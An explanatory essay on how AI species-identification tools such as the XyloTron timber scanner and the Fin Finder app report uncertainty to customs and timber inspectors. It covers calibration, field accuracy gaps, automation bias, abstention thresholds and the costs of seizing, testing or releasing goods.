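# How AI identification tools should communicate uncertainty to enforcers who cannot check them

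## What an identification says and what an enforcer does with it

An AI identification tool, or identifier, is software that assigns a name or category to something observed, such as a species to a piece of wood, a person to a face in a photograph, or "handgun" to a shape on a camera feed. The enforcers who act on these identifications are officials who can detain, seize, search or arrest, including timber inspectors, customs officers and police. Many of them cannot tell whether an identification is right.

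A timber inspector at a port is a typical case. The inspector smooths the end of a plank, holds a small camera against it and reads the name of a wood on a laptop. The name may be that of a species covered by CITES, the treaty that regulates international trade in endangered animals and plants. If the shipment's papers list a different wood, the inspector has grounds to stop the shipment but cannot test the scanner's answer. The USDA Forest Service's *XyloTron and XyloPhone* page, which describes one such scanner, gives the shortage of trained people as a reason for building it. Screeners mostly work with a hand lens, and too few of them know how to read what it shows, so the scanner goes to the people least able to notice its mistakes.

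### From the plank to the seizure

The XyloTron illustrates the steps well because its developers published the whole design. *The XyloTron* (Ravindran, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) describes a scanner that costs less than $1,500 and photographs a square of wood 6.35 millimetres on a side. The developers sanded their reference specimens to a very fine finish before photographing them. A plank on a dock may have saw marks or dirt on it, and an enforcer cannot tell from the name the device returns that the picture was poor.

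The picture then goes through a neural network, which gives a score to each category it was trained on. The 2020 model had twelve categories, into which the researchers had grouped 31 species. Unless the model has a "none of these" option, it will assign a plank of any other wood to one of the twelve. The researchers had about seven pictures of each specimen and chose the category that most of them received, so a four-to-three split produces the same name as a unanimous vote.

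Many identification tools also apply a threshold and return a result only when the score is above it. Unless the screen shows the score, a case that barely clears the threshold looks the same as one that clears it easily. Showing the score can also mislead. In face recognition, the similarity score is the software's measure of how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person.

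The displayed name can also be more precise than the evidence. Wood anatomy can usually distinguish genera, but often not the species within them. The UN drugs and crime office's *Best Practice Guide for Forensic Timber Identification* (2016) says machine vision can identify the genus, but only "occasionally" the species. Yet XyloTron's *Protecting forests and global supply chains through wood species identification*, a web page for prospective users, advertises "98-100% accuracy" and prints a figure beside each of some forty species, without stating the test conditions. The figure for bigleaf mahogany, which CITES covers, is 98%. Even if that figure is correct, it describes how the model did on past samples, and an inspector could easily misread it as the chance that this plank is mahogany.

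According to the Forest Service, field screening is meant to move legal products quickly into trade and to establish probable cause to seize the rest for forensic analysis. Probable cause requires much less evidence than a conviction, and *Classification of CITES-listed and other neotropical Meliaceae wood images* argues that field tools can therefore give coarser and less certain answers than a laboratory. That seems right as long as the laboratory work follows. UNODC calls the field result "necessarily preliminary" and expects a definitive identification before any prosecution. Forensic scientists call such a result presumptive. Alex Wiedenhoeft, a co-inventor of the scanner, described the same sequence to the trade magazine Wood Floor Business. If the manifest lists pine but the device indicates rosewood, the officer halts the shipment, sets it aside and sends specimens for verification.

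Field screening is the first step and, as Ravindran and colleagues note, the only one in some jurisdictions. There, a preliminary result becomes final without anyone deciding that it should. Even where a laboratory test follows, the word "preliminary" is in the manual but may not be on the screen. Under UNODC's procedure, the officer notifies a supervisor, and perhaps criminal investigators, who are likely to hear "rosewood" without the word "preliminary".

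### Counting right and wrong answers

Calibration is agreement between the confidence an identifier states and how often it is right. If a tool labels 100 identifications "90%" and about 90 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 70 are correct, it is overconfident, and an inspector who takes the label at face value will be wrong three times as often as expected. Calibration can only be measured over many cases, after someone has found out the correct answers. Even if the tool is perfectly calibrated, about ten of the 100 identifications will be wrong, and the inspector cannot tell from the label which ones.

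Calculating the other basic measures requires counts of both protected and lawful cases. Suppose a scanner checks 100 planks, 20 of protected wood and 80 of lawful wood, and flags 18 of the protected planks and 8 of the lawful ones.

- The false positive rate is the share of lawful cases that the tool wrongly flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of protected cases that it misses: 2 of 20, also 10%.
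- The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right: 18 of 26, or 69%.

An officer with a flagged plank needs to know the probability that it is protected wood. That probability is much lower than one might expect from two error rates of 10%. It depends on how common protected wood is, so it drops when the same scanner is moved to a port where nearly all the wood is lawful.

An identifier abstains when it gives no name, or only a broader one such as a genus, because its answer is too uncertain. Coverage is the share of cases in which it gives an answer. If the scanner returns no name for the 20 planks with the least certain scores, coverage falls to 80%. If six of the ten mistakes were among those 20, the error rate halves, from 10 in 100 to 4 in 80. Someone else then has to identify the 20 planks, and whether the lower error rate justifies that extra work depends on the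 consequences of each kind of mistake.

### Three meanings of "cannot check"

Some enforcers could check an identification but do not have the time. The XyloTron has an ultraviolet lamp, which can separate some woods that look alike in ordinary light. Black locust, for example, glows yellow-green under it and red mulberry does not. Ravindran and colleagues calculated that a user who switched on the lamp and looked could raise accuracy from 97.7% to 99.1%. The check is quick, but the gain is only a calculation, and it assumes the user has some reason to doubt the first answer. A tool that gives only a name provides no such reason. Displaying uncertainty would show a busy officer which planks to spend an extra minute checking.

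Other enforcers can check an identification only through a laboratory or an expert. UNODC's guide suggests sending close-up photographs to a wood anatomist elsewhere, who can answer quickly. It put laboratory prices at under $100 a sample for wood anatomy and $100 to $300 for genetics, which takes several days. The wait may matter more than the price. *Fraud and misrepresentation in retail forest products* (Wiedenhoeft, Simeone and colleagues, 2019) surveyed American experts outside the Forest Service's laboratory. The 13 who gave details identified about 830 specimens a year in total. Those who charged by the specimen asked $50 to $200 and took from a few days to a few weeks.

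Experts also make mistakes. Five of these laboratories took a test of 55 specimens, and one attempted only ten. Of the specimens they chose to attempt, the other four identified the correct genus for an average of about 80% of domestic woods and about 50% of exotic ones. Exotic woods are, on average, riskier in trade. Sending a case to an expert therefore settles it only if the expert has a good record on that kind of wood, and an inspector is unlikely to know whether the expert does.

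Some enforcers cannot check an identification at all. Charcoal inspectors come close to this. Ravindran and colleagues knew of no programme that trained field staff to identify charcoal, so an inspector without access to a laboratory has only the identifier's answer. An officer who must respond within seconds to an alert about a weapon also has only the tool's answer, because any check would come too late.

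How much a wrong name matters depends on what the enforcer does next. A second look (another photograph, the lamp, the paperwork again) takes minutes and leaves nothing to undo. In a hold, the owner pays for storage and waits for the laboratory, but the goods can be returned. After a seizure, the owner may have to go to court to recover the goods, and the buyer may have gone elsewhere by then. An arrest deprives a person of hours or days of liberty, which release does not restore. Letting the shipment go can also be difficult to reverse, because timber that has left the port is hard to find again.

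An output that amply justifies a closer inspection may be far too weak to justify a seizure. But an enforcer who cannot check the identification learns nothing useful from a closer inspection, and has to choose among actions with more serious consequences.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output over other evidence, called an error of commission, or to miss what the automation missed, called an error of omission. An inspector makes an error of commission by seizing a lawful plank because the scanner identified it as a protected wood, even though its smell and colour suggested another species. An error of omission can happen when the scanner flags nothing and the inspector stops looking. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating medical software, describes how clinicians can treat a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance, and customs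 officers could plausibly do the same.

The idea came out of aviation. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied it with NASA's Ames Research Center as cockpits were gaining more automatic aids. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and some without. The researchers told students with the aid that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

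The students in this experiment underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was 94%. They still followed it against instruments they knew to be accurate, so a general warning that an identification tool makes mistakes probably does little. Overall, students who had the aid handled about 89 of 100 events correctly, compared with 84 without it, which counts against simply taking such tools away.

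Some obvious remedies did poorly in later work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a second officer reading the same screen may not be much of a safeguard. They also found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and found that making them accountable had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and erred less. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, and an enforcer who writes up the grounds for a seizure afterwards could do the same.

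Lee and Moray studied operators of industrial processes in 1992. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, they found that people defer to automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. An inspector who knows little about wood has hardly any confidence in their own judgment to weigh against their trust in the tool.

These findings are hard to apply to enforcement. Skitka's students were wrong to follow the aid because they had accurate gauges in front of them and could have looked. An inspector with no other source of information is not ignoring anything, so "bias" is perhaps the wrong word, and training in vigilance would not help. The output itself has to include any reason for doubt.

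Medicine has supplied much of the evidence since. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The best recent review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), covered 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. Professional experience was the most consistent protection, which is a problem for tools meant to replace it. Explanations of the software's reasoning often failed to help and sometimes increased trust in wrong advice. Greater effort at verification helped, but stressing people's responsibility did not, much as with the pilots, so a line on the screen reminding officers that the decision is theirs would probably change little.

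Experience also gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the reviewed experiments, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The tool was a simulation, correct on all of the first ten images and wrong on 12 of the next 40, so the size of the drop cannot be generalized to a customs shed.

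*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people less compliant. It compared 1,592 members of the American public with West Point cadets. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. These percentages seem to be shares of all trials, including those with good advice, so they cannot be compared directly with Skitka's 3.92 out of six. The experiment also did not test errors of omission.

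Romeo and Conti also report three studies that found no general automation bias. One of them, by Selten and colleagues, tested 124 police officers on scenarios such as a burglary and a stabbing, and is the only study in the review that tested police. The officers tended to accept recommendations that matched their own judgement and to distrust those that did not. If the police result holds at the port, an inspector who has no opinion about the wood but already suspects the importer will readily accept "rosewood" and question "pine".

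## A timber scanner in Ghana: 97 percent in the laboratory, 72 percent in the field

The XyloTron's developers tested the scanner in Ghana with the country's Forestry Commission and its Forestry Research Institute. *Image Based Identification of Ghanaian Timbers Using the XyloTron* (Ravindran, Ebanyenle and colleagues, 2019) reports that their model named the right genus in 97% of laboratory pictures but for only 72% of the specimens that people scanned in the field. The model is seven years old, and a current one would probably do better in both settings. But Hwang and Sugiyama knew of no other wood identifier with reported field use when they wrote their 2021 review, *Computer vision-based wood identification and its expansion and contribution potentials*, and nobody seems to have published a later field trial.

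### From end grain to a decision

The scanner photographs end grain, the surface exposed by sawing across a trunk. The pores that carried water, the rays running outward from the centre and the bands of storage tissue form patterns that differ from genus to genus. The researchers photographed 413 specimens from wood collections, covering 38 species in 15 genera that matter to Ghana's timber trade, and trained a neural network to sort the pictures by genus.

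A forensic wood expert first removed pictures that showed misidentified wood or atypical anatomy, which left 2,187. The mislabelled pictures had to be removed, but removing the atypical ones made the laboratory test easier than the field, where nobody screens out atypical wood. The researchers kept about 15% of the pictures for testing and never put the same specimen in both the training set and the test set. The test set was still small for some genera, and for *Lophira* it consisted of 12 pictures of one specimen.

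For each new picture, the network computes a raw score for every genus. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into confidences by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing the result by the total for all the genera. The confidences always add up to 100%, whatever wood is under the camera. The formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the network is right, even though they look like probabilities. For example, if there were only three woods, with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the top one would get a confidence of 87%. If a different training run stretched the scores to 7.5, 4.5 and 1.5, the ranking would stay the same, but the top confidence would rise to 95%. Accuracy would also stay the same, because it counts only right and wrong names. A laboratory accuracy of 97% therefore doesn't show whether the network's confidences are calibrated.

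The inspector then checks the top name against the shipment's papers, and a mismatch is grounds to detain the shipment. In the typical fraud, the papers list a cheap wood but the shipment contains a valuable or endangered one that looks similar.

The drop in accuracy greatly reduces the share of detentions that are justified. Suppose 10 of 100 planks have false papers and the scanner's results contradict all ten. At 97% accuracy, the results would also contradict the papers for about 3 of the 90 planks with accurate papers, so about 10 of the 13 detentions would be justified. At 72%, they would contradict accurate papers for about 25 planks, and only about 10 of the 35 detentions would be justified.

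### The field trial

Several people used four scanners to test 488 specimens at three field sites and the research institute's own wood collection. Ravindran and colleagues gave one accuracy figure for all four places, so accuracy at the field sites alone may have been lower. The laboratory and field figures are also not quite comparable, because the 97% is the share of pictures identified correctly and the 72% is the share of specimens.

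The users noted whether each name was right and, if not, which name had come up. The study does not include the confidence scores, its biggest gap for anyone designing a warning. If the wrong names mostly had scores around 50%, an inspector could have caught many of them by sending low-scoring planks for testing, but if they had scores of 95%, no warning based on the displayed score would have helped.

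Some errors were confusions between woods with similar anatomy, but anatomy did not clearly explain the errors for one genus, *Canarium*. The researchers suspected distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. For example, the field specimens came from trees of varying maturity. *Caveat emptor* (Ravindran and Wiedenhoeft, 2022) added that botanists look for trees with typical anatomy, while loggers look for large, well-formed trees that are easy to harvest.

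The usual alternatives in the field were no test or a judgement by colour and smell. Compared with those, a tool that picks the right genus out of 15 nearly three times in four is useful for deciding which planks to check again, but it is a poor basis for a seizure.

### What an untrained inspector can learn from the screen

The laptop showed the picture being examined, the three genera with the highest confidence scores, and a reference picture for each. Ravindran and colleagues wanted operators to compare the pictures, so that they would add some human judgement and learn wood anatomy. A trained inspector can make that comparison, but whether it helps anyone else depends on how closely the wrong genera resemble the right one.

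Ravindran, Owens and colleagues (2021) describe a later model for Peru in *Field-Deployable Computer Vision Wood Identification of Peruvian Timbers*. They sorted its 39 errors in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the model on most of the specimens and tests it on the rest. In 13 errors the two woods look alike. In 11 the specimen was unusual for its kind. The other 15 involved woods that a trained person would probably not confuse.

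A careful comparison with the reference picture might therefore have exposed about 15 of the 39 errors. In many of the other 24, the comparison would have made an inspector more confident in the wrong answer. For example, the model mistook one atypical piece of *Virola* for *Swietenia*, the genus of bigleaf mahogany, and the two woods have pores of similar size and grouping.

The three numbers can be useful even to someone who knows no wood anatomy. Confidences of 52%, 44% and 2% mean that the software barely separates two woods, and taking another picture takes little effort. Confidences of 96%, 2% and 1% are harder to use, because the inspector cannot know whether they are calibrated. The inspector also cannot tell from the numbers that a plank belongs to none of the 15 genera. Later XyloTron software also displays the combined confidence of all the remaining classes, but those classes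 include only woods in the model.

In the Ghana study, Ravindran and colleagues mentioned, but did not build, a better interface that would recommend further testing according to the uncertainty of the prediction. An inspector who doesn't know how to interpret "71%" can follow "take two more pictures" or "send a sample to the laboratory". Someone has to decide in advance which confidence scores lead to which instruction. That requires an estimate of how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and confidence scores that are reliable in the field.

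### Peru, the Philippines and the missing calibration data

The USDA Forest Service describes the XyloTron project as ongoing and lists models for woods from North America, Colombia, Ghana and Peru. The Peruvian model covered 228 species in 24 classes and reached 97% in cross-validation. The researchers then tried it on 119 specimens from a Mississippi collection that had supplied no training pictures, with different operators and different scanners. Accuracy fell to 86.5%. All 119 specimens were finely sanded collection wood, so fresh timber and hurried operators would probably have lowered it further. (The same paper puts the earlier drop in Ghana at 10%, but the Ghana study's own figures give 25 percentage points.)

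The right name was among the model's top two for 92.4% of the specimens, which Ravindran and colleagues considered arguably sufficient for probable cause. Whether it is sufficient depends on how inspectors use the two names. If they detained a shipment only when neither name matched the declared wood, false alarms on correctly declared wood would fall from about 13% to 8%. But more fraud would probably get through, since smugglers declare woods that resemble the real ones, and the model is likely to rank a lookalike second.

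Some published accuracies are much less reliable than these. Ravindran and Wiedenhoeft trained a model on another team's pictures of ten North American hardwoods. It scored 98.5% in cross-validation but 32% on 50 independent specimens. The picture set contained duplicates, many pictures showed no useful anatomy, and 52% of the pictures labelled mulberry looked like catalpa, a different tree. With well-prepared pictures of the same ten woods, accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points.

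Their paper proposes eight quality standards for developers, none of which concerns calibration. The most important is that no tree may contribute pictures to both training and testing. *WoodBR-Cross* (2026), a public set of Brazilian wood pictures, now builds this separation into its benchmark. Another standard is that an expert should examine which woods a model confuses, because mistaking an endangered wood for a common one is worse than confusing two common ones.

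The XyloTron web page offers front-line officers "98-100% accuracy". By the developers' own standard, that figure would need field data to support it. In the Ghana study, Ravindran and colleagues wrote that a claim without such data "at best represents an optimistic projection".

Part of the field gap comes from how people prepare the wood and handle the camera, and this part is easier to fix. *Evaluation of Test Specimen Surface Preparation on Macroscopic Computer Vision Wood Identification* (Ravindran, Owens and colleagues, 2023) tested the Peruvian model on the same 167 specimens sanded to different finishes. Accuracy was 62.9% with the coarsest sandpaper (80 grit), 88.6% with 240 grit and 89.2% with the finest. Sanding a plank from 80 to 240 grit takes about 20 seconds with a cordless drill.

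In *Robustness of a macroscopic computer-vision wood identification model to digital perturbations*, Owens, Ravindran and colleagues (2024) digitally altered pictures of the finely sanded specimens. Scratches had little effect on accuracy. A strong blue tint cut it by 50.9 points, a twofold zoom by 56.9, and heavy blur across the whole picture by 76.0, to about 13%. They suggest a program that checks each picture for blur and, if necessary, tells the operator to flatten the surface and photograph it again. This is a kind of abstention that requires no probability estimate, and an untrained inspector can follow the instruction immediately.

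Inspectors can misread a score from Xylorix, a smartphone app that works with a clip-on lens, even when the model is good. Mendoza, Daracan and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Wood Identification in the Philippines*, built a yes-or-no model for each of five hardwoods. Each model gives a score from 0 to 100, averaged over many pictures, and a score of 50 or more counts as a yes. The model for Ipil, a premium hardwood, missed 9 of 18 Ipil specimens. Four of those nine scored between 35 and 50, and no specimen of any other wood scored above 34.1. An inspector who read a score of 40 as a 40% chance of Ipil would conclude that the wood was probably something else, even though every specimen in that range in this test was Ipil.

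"The calibration is off", Mendoza and colleagues write, and they propose lowering the Ipil cut-off to 35. That would reduce the misses to 5 of 18 without adding a false alarm, but this result comes from the same 57 specimens they used to choose the cut-off. The new cut-off is less than one point above the highest score of another wood, so it may cause false alarms on new specimens. Their Rain Tree model recognised all three Rain Tree specimens and wrongly flagged 3 of the 46 others. Its false positive rate was only 6.5%, but half of its flags were wrong.

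Nobody seems to have published a full calibration measurement for a wood identifier. In the Peruvian study, Ravindran and colleagues said a deployed system should take calibration into account, but they did not measure it. Calibration measured in the laboratory might not hold in the field anyway. For general image models, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition* (2022) reports calibration errors many times higher when the test includes categories absent from training.

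### When to release, test or seize

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a recognition system should decline to identify an object. The system should answer only if the probability of its most likely answer is above a threshold, which depends on the relative penalties for a mistake and a refusal. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no question. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for a refusal, the system should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and refuse in between.

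When the tool gives no identification at a port, enforcers send a sample to a laboratory. The two possible mistakes, seizing lawful wood and releasing illegal wood, cause different losses. Suppose, for illustration, that the first causes a loss of 20 and the second a loss of 10, while a laboratory test causes a loss of 2 and always shows whether the wood is legal. Let p be the probability that the wood is illegal.

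- Releasing the wood costs 10p on average, because it is a mistake only if the wood is illegal.
- Seizing it costs 20(1 − p), because it is a mistake only if the wood is lawful.
- Testing it costs 2 in either case.

Releasing is better than testing when 10p is less than 2, which means p is below 0.2. Seizing is better than testing when 20(1 − p) is less than 2, which means p is above 0.9. Between 0.2 and 0.9, the inspector should test.

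| Probability that the wood is illegal | Cost of releasing | Cost of testing | Cost of seizing | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 | 19 | Release |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 10 | Test |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 4 | Test |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2 | 1 | Seize |

At 80%, seizing costs twice as much on average as testing, even though many people would feel sure enough to act. Without a laboratory, the inspector should seize whenever p is above two-thirds, where releasing and seizing cost the same. Testing therefore spares some owners a seizure and catches some illegal wood that would otherwise go through. If delay and storage raised the cost of a test to 5, the inspector should test only when p is between 0.5 and 0.75. If it rose above about 6.7, the inspector should never test.

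The p in this rule is the probability that the wood is illegal, not the confidence beside the top name. Suppose the papers declare *Ceiba*, and the screen shows *Ceiba* at 70% and *Triplochiton*, which the Ghana model sometimes confused with it, at 25%. An inspector who sees only the top name would release the wood because it matches the papers. But if the confidences are calibrated, there is a 30% chance that the wood is something else. If any false declaration is illegal, the inspector should send a sample for testing. At a port where almost all papers are honest, the true probability of fraud would be lower than 30%, and the software should account for that.

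Agencies rarely know how much harm a wrongful seizure does. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead starts from limits on the share of cases that the system may refuse to classify. Port officials who can pay for 20 tests a week know their limit, even if they cannot estimate the harm of ruining an importer. Setting the limit is still a judgement about how many mistakes are acceptable, and the agency should make it, not the developer.

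### When the confidence is too high

The rule leads to the right action only if p is correct. Suppose the scanner marks 100 planks as 95% likely to be illegal, and that this confidence was calibrated in the laboratory, where 95 of 100 such planks were illegal. At that rate, seizing all 100 would cost 5 × 20 = 100, half the cost of testing them all.

Suppose that in the field only 72 of the 100 planks are illegal, a figure borrowed from the overall accuracy in Ghana only as an example. Seizing all 100 would cost 28 × 20 = 560, while testing them would cost 200. The inspector should therefore test, but the screen still shows 95%, so the inspector seizes the planks and the owners of 28 of them lose lawful wood. Overconfidence can also let illegal wood through. If the screen shows a 5% chance that the wood is illegal when the true chance is 28%, the inspector releases 100 planks at a cost of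 280, when testing them would cost 200.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The lower cut-off for Ipil is a simple example. Recalibrating the scanner with field data is a more complete remedy. The agency would scan planks at its own ports, record the confidences, have a laboratory identify the wood, and count how often the scanner was right at each confidence level. If planks marked 95% are illegal 72% of the time, the software should display 72%, and the rule will then send them to the laboratory.

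The inspector needs to know only which side of a threshold the probability is on. In the example, confidences around 20% and 90% therefore have to be accurate, but the difference between 50% and 60% doesn't matter. Checking about 100 planks with confidences near 90% would show how often such identifications are correct, to within roughly 6 percentage points. Identifying those planks by wood anatomy would cost less than $10,000, based on UNODC's price of under $100 a sample.

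The agency also has to test a random sample of the planks that inspectors would otherwise release or seize outright. The rule calls for tests only on planks with probabilities between 20% and 90%, so those tests alone would not show how often the most confident answers are wrong. Recalibration can correct the probabilities only if the model still ranks the specimens well, as it did with Ipil. A badly blurred picture makes the ranking unreliable, so the inspector needs a new picture.

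### A key that an inspector can question

Ghana's timber inspectors have used a manual, not the scanner, as their standard reference. *WhatWood?* describes how Spessert, Owens and colleagues turned the manual into a free smartphone app, released in 2025. The manual's core is an identification key, a series of two-way choices about features that an inspector can see through a hand lens. The four Ghanaians who co-wrote the manual had also worked on the scanner study, and in 2021 and 2022 they trained more than 100 inspectors to use the manual. The inspectorate needed a standardised manual to meet the requirements of an international accreditation, so its use of one does not reflect a judgment of the scanner.

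In the app, each choice comes with reference pictures that the inspector can enlarge, and the last choice leads to a page describing the wood. An inspector who is unsure about one step, such as whether the storage tissue forms bands, can go back and see if the other branch leads to a better match. A supervisor, or an expert working for the importer, can repeat the choices on the same plank, whereas with the scanner they can only repeat the photograph.

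The key is slower than the scanner and requires training, and an early wrong choice leads to a name that looks as definite as a correct one. The app doesn't display a confidence level either. But inspectors can note the step where they hesitated, which gives the laboratory something specific to check. The app also includes quizzes on the features, so inspectors can practise the skill they would need to judge the scanner's reference pictures.

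The two tools would probably work better together. The scanner would suggest a name in seconds, and the inspector would then open the page for that wood and check its features with a lens. This would expose some of the errors that make no anatomical sense, like the 15 in Peru. It would not separate woods that differ only under a microscope, such as Ipil and its relative Tindalo. For those two, a good tool would give both names.

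The key also covers more woods: the manual describes 86, while the 2019 model could return only 15 genera.

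## Naming protected species from photographs

The timber scanner photographs a cut surface from a fixed distance. But an officer inspecting dried shark fins, or an investigator going through online listings, works from ordinary photographs, which may not show the feature that separates a protected species from a common one. Only the newest of three recent tools for such photographs has a documented way to return a result of "uncertain".

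### Fins, claws and carvings

Singapore's National Parks Board piloted Fin Finder, a phone app for customs inspectors, in 2022. The officer photographs a shark or ray fin and gets a species name within seconds. The first release covered 35 species, including 14 in CITES Appendix II, the list of species that traders need a permit to sell across borders. The app's store page, Conservation International's *Fin Finder* (2022), gives a species accuracy of 89.4% and mentions more than 15,000 training photographs. It does not describe the test, so readers cannot tell how many fins it included, how many errors involved listed species, or whether pictures of the same fin appeared in both the training and test sets. Neither the store page nor the project page, Wild Me's *The first AI-based mobile app for shark and ray fin identification*, mentions a confidence figure or an "unknown" answer.

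The app also changed which fins reach a laboratory. Previously, according to NParks' *Singapore develops Asia's first AI-based mobile app*, officers collected fins from each shipment for DNA testing, which took up to a week on average. Under the new procedure, officers check fins with the app and send suspicious shipments for DNA testing, according to a written answer to parliament by the Ministry of National Development, MND (2023). If the app mistakes an unlisted species for a listed one, the importer is delayed by about a week. After the opposite mistake, the shipment may go through untested, and nobody learns of the error unless NParks also tests a random sample of cleared fins.

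*Detection of trade in products derived from threatened species using machine learning* (Kulkarni, Wu and Di Minin, 2025) describes a detector for elephant, pangolin and tiger products. The International Fund for Animal Welfare supplied 39,941 pictures, more than half showing lookalikes made of materials such as wood, marble and plastic. The model draws a box around each object and names it. Its accuracy was 84.2% overall and above 90% for pangolin and tiger products, but only 71.1% for elephant products, probably because so many other things resemble carved ivory.

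The researchers then tested the model in a phone app on 138 more pictures, and it got 126 right, or 91.3%. But only 21 of the pictures showed ordinary objects, and the app wrongly flagged six of them, a false positive rate of 29%. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 50%. In a real market, most objects are ordinary. If 10 of 100 objects came from protected animals, the app would flag nearly all 10, but at a rate of 29% it would also flag about 26 of the other 90, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong.

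Kulkarni and colleagues do not describe a confidence score or an "unknown" answer, and they leave uncertainty estimates to future work. News coverage, such as Ionescu's *A new AI tool could help fight online wildlife trafficking* (2026), presented the detector as a way to choose items for closer inspection. The test supports this use but little beyond it.

*Automated identification of ivory carvings using machine learning* (Tamosiunas, Mozzon and colleagues, October 2026) describes a classifier that can answer "uncertain". It separates ivory from bone in pictures like those on online marketplaces, where sellers disguise ivory as "bovine bone". For each pixel of the object, the network estimates one probability for ivory and one for bone. The program subtracts the bone probability from the ivory probability, divides the result by their sum, and averages these values over the object to give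 a score from −1 (bone) to +1 (ivory). It labels the object ivory if the score is above 0.3, bone if it is below −0.3, and "uncertain" if it is in between.

The test used 131 pictures from Wikimedia Commons, after an ivory expert had checked the labels. The classifier was right on 59% of them, wrong on 14% and uncertain on 27%. Its coverage was therefore 73%, and about 81% of the answers it gave were right. (The paper also gives this figure as 83%.)

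The classifier can give a definite answer on fairly weak evidence. It scores each pixel by subtracting the probability of bone from the probability of ivory, and it answers "ivory" when the average score passes 0.3, which requires an average probability of ivory just over 65%. The researchers could raise the cut-off and accept more results of "uncertain", but the classifier would still tend to label dark objects ivory and well-lit ones bone. It may therefore flag an honest seller's poorly lit cow bone and miss a smuggler's well-lit ivory. The researchers offer it as a first-pass screen, so a wrong flag takes up a few minutes of an investigator's time, provided that someone checks properly before acting.

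### A species the model has never seen

There are about 1,000 species of sharks and rays, according to *Singapore's Efforts in Combatting Illegal Trade in Sharks and Rays* (Xie, 2023). CITES covered 134 of them by July 2024, according to Jabado and Abercrombie's (2024) identification guide for inspectors. Fin Finder's first release could name only 35 species, so it lacked at least 99 of the 134, although the developers presumably began with the fins that inspectors see most. A species that is absent from a model's training data is an unknown class. Unless the app can decline to answer, it gives a fin from an unknown class one of its 35 names. *Identify a Photo*, a help page on a small marine-life website, suggests trying the site's own tool on a dog and warns that it has the same defect, because it will name any photograph as a marine organism.

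A tool can also give the wrong name with high confidence. The softmax formula converts raw scores into confidences that add up to 100%, using only the differences between the scores. If a fin scores 4, 1 and 0 for three known sharks, the top confidence is 94%. If a fin from an unknown species matches all three much less well, and each score is 3 points lower (1, −2 and −3), the top confidence is still 94%. The low scores were evidence that the fin belonged to none of the three, but the confidences don't reflect it.

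Adding a "none of these" class helps only with objects that developers thought to include in it. The smartphone detector has such a class, but the training pictures for that class show lookalikes made of materials such as wood, marble and plastic. A hippopotamus tooth is neither an elephant product nor an imitation made from such materials, so the training provides no basis for assigning it to either class.

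### Thresholds, distances and lookalikes

The simplest remedy is to reject a photograph when the model's highest confidence score falls below a threshold. *DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that covered 10,000 species. With a threshold that did not reduce accuracy on those species, even the best image model rejected under 2% of flowers and under 1% of butterflies from species it did not cover. With a stricter threshold, it rejected 26% of the flowers, 9% of the butterflies and 93% of pictures of aircraft. Thresholds work poorly on close relatives of the species a model covers, although they work well on objects that an officer would never confuse with wildlife.

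Another approach is to measure how far a picture lies from everything the model knows, before softmax discards that information. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Network Identification of Limnonectes Species and New Class Detection*, did this for four Southeast Asian stream frogs from a group that biologists treated as a single species for about 200 years. Their network turns a picture of a frog's leg into a list of numbers, z, that describes the skin. For each known species, the researchers calculate the average list, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that describes how much the numbers vary. The squared distance from a new picture to that species is

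(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Σ⁻¹ divides by the variation, so a deviation counts for more if frogs of that species rarely differ in that respect. If even the nearest species is farther away than a set limit, the program reports a possible new species.

Distance methods are less reliable when the unknown species closely resembles a known one, as smuggled lookalikes usually do. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, compared methods on Central American insects, mostly by how often each method rated a random unknown insect as stranger than a random known one. A recent distance method did so 97% of the time when the unknown insect was not a moth, but 88% when it was an unknown species from the same region, which can share wing shapes and colours with the known ones.

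Their own method compares the insect with the species it resembles and with that species' lookalikes. During training, the model sees additional species that it never has to name, and it keeps a reference point for each. When the model is about to name species A, it counts it against that identification if the picture lies closer to a lookalike's reference point than to the centre of A. The figure for local unknowns rose to 96%. About two-thirds of the gain over a model trained only on known species came from adding the lookalikes to the training alone. A developer of a fin app would probably gain most by photographing the fins of unlisted sharks as carefully as those of listed ones.

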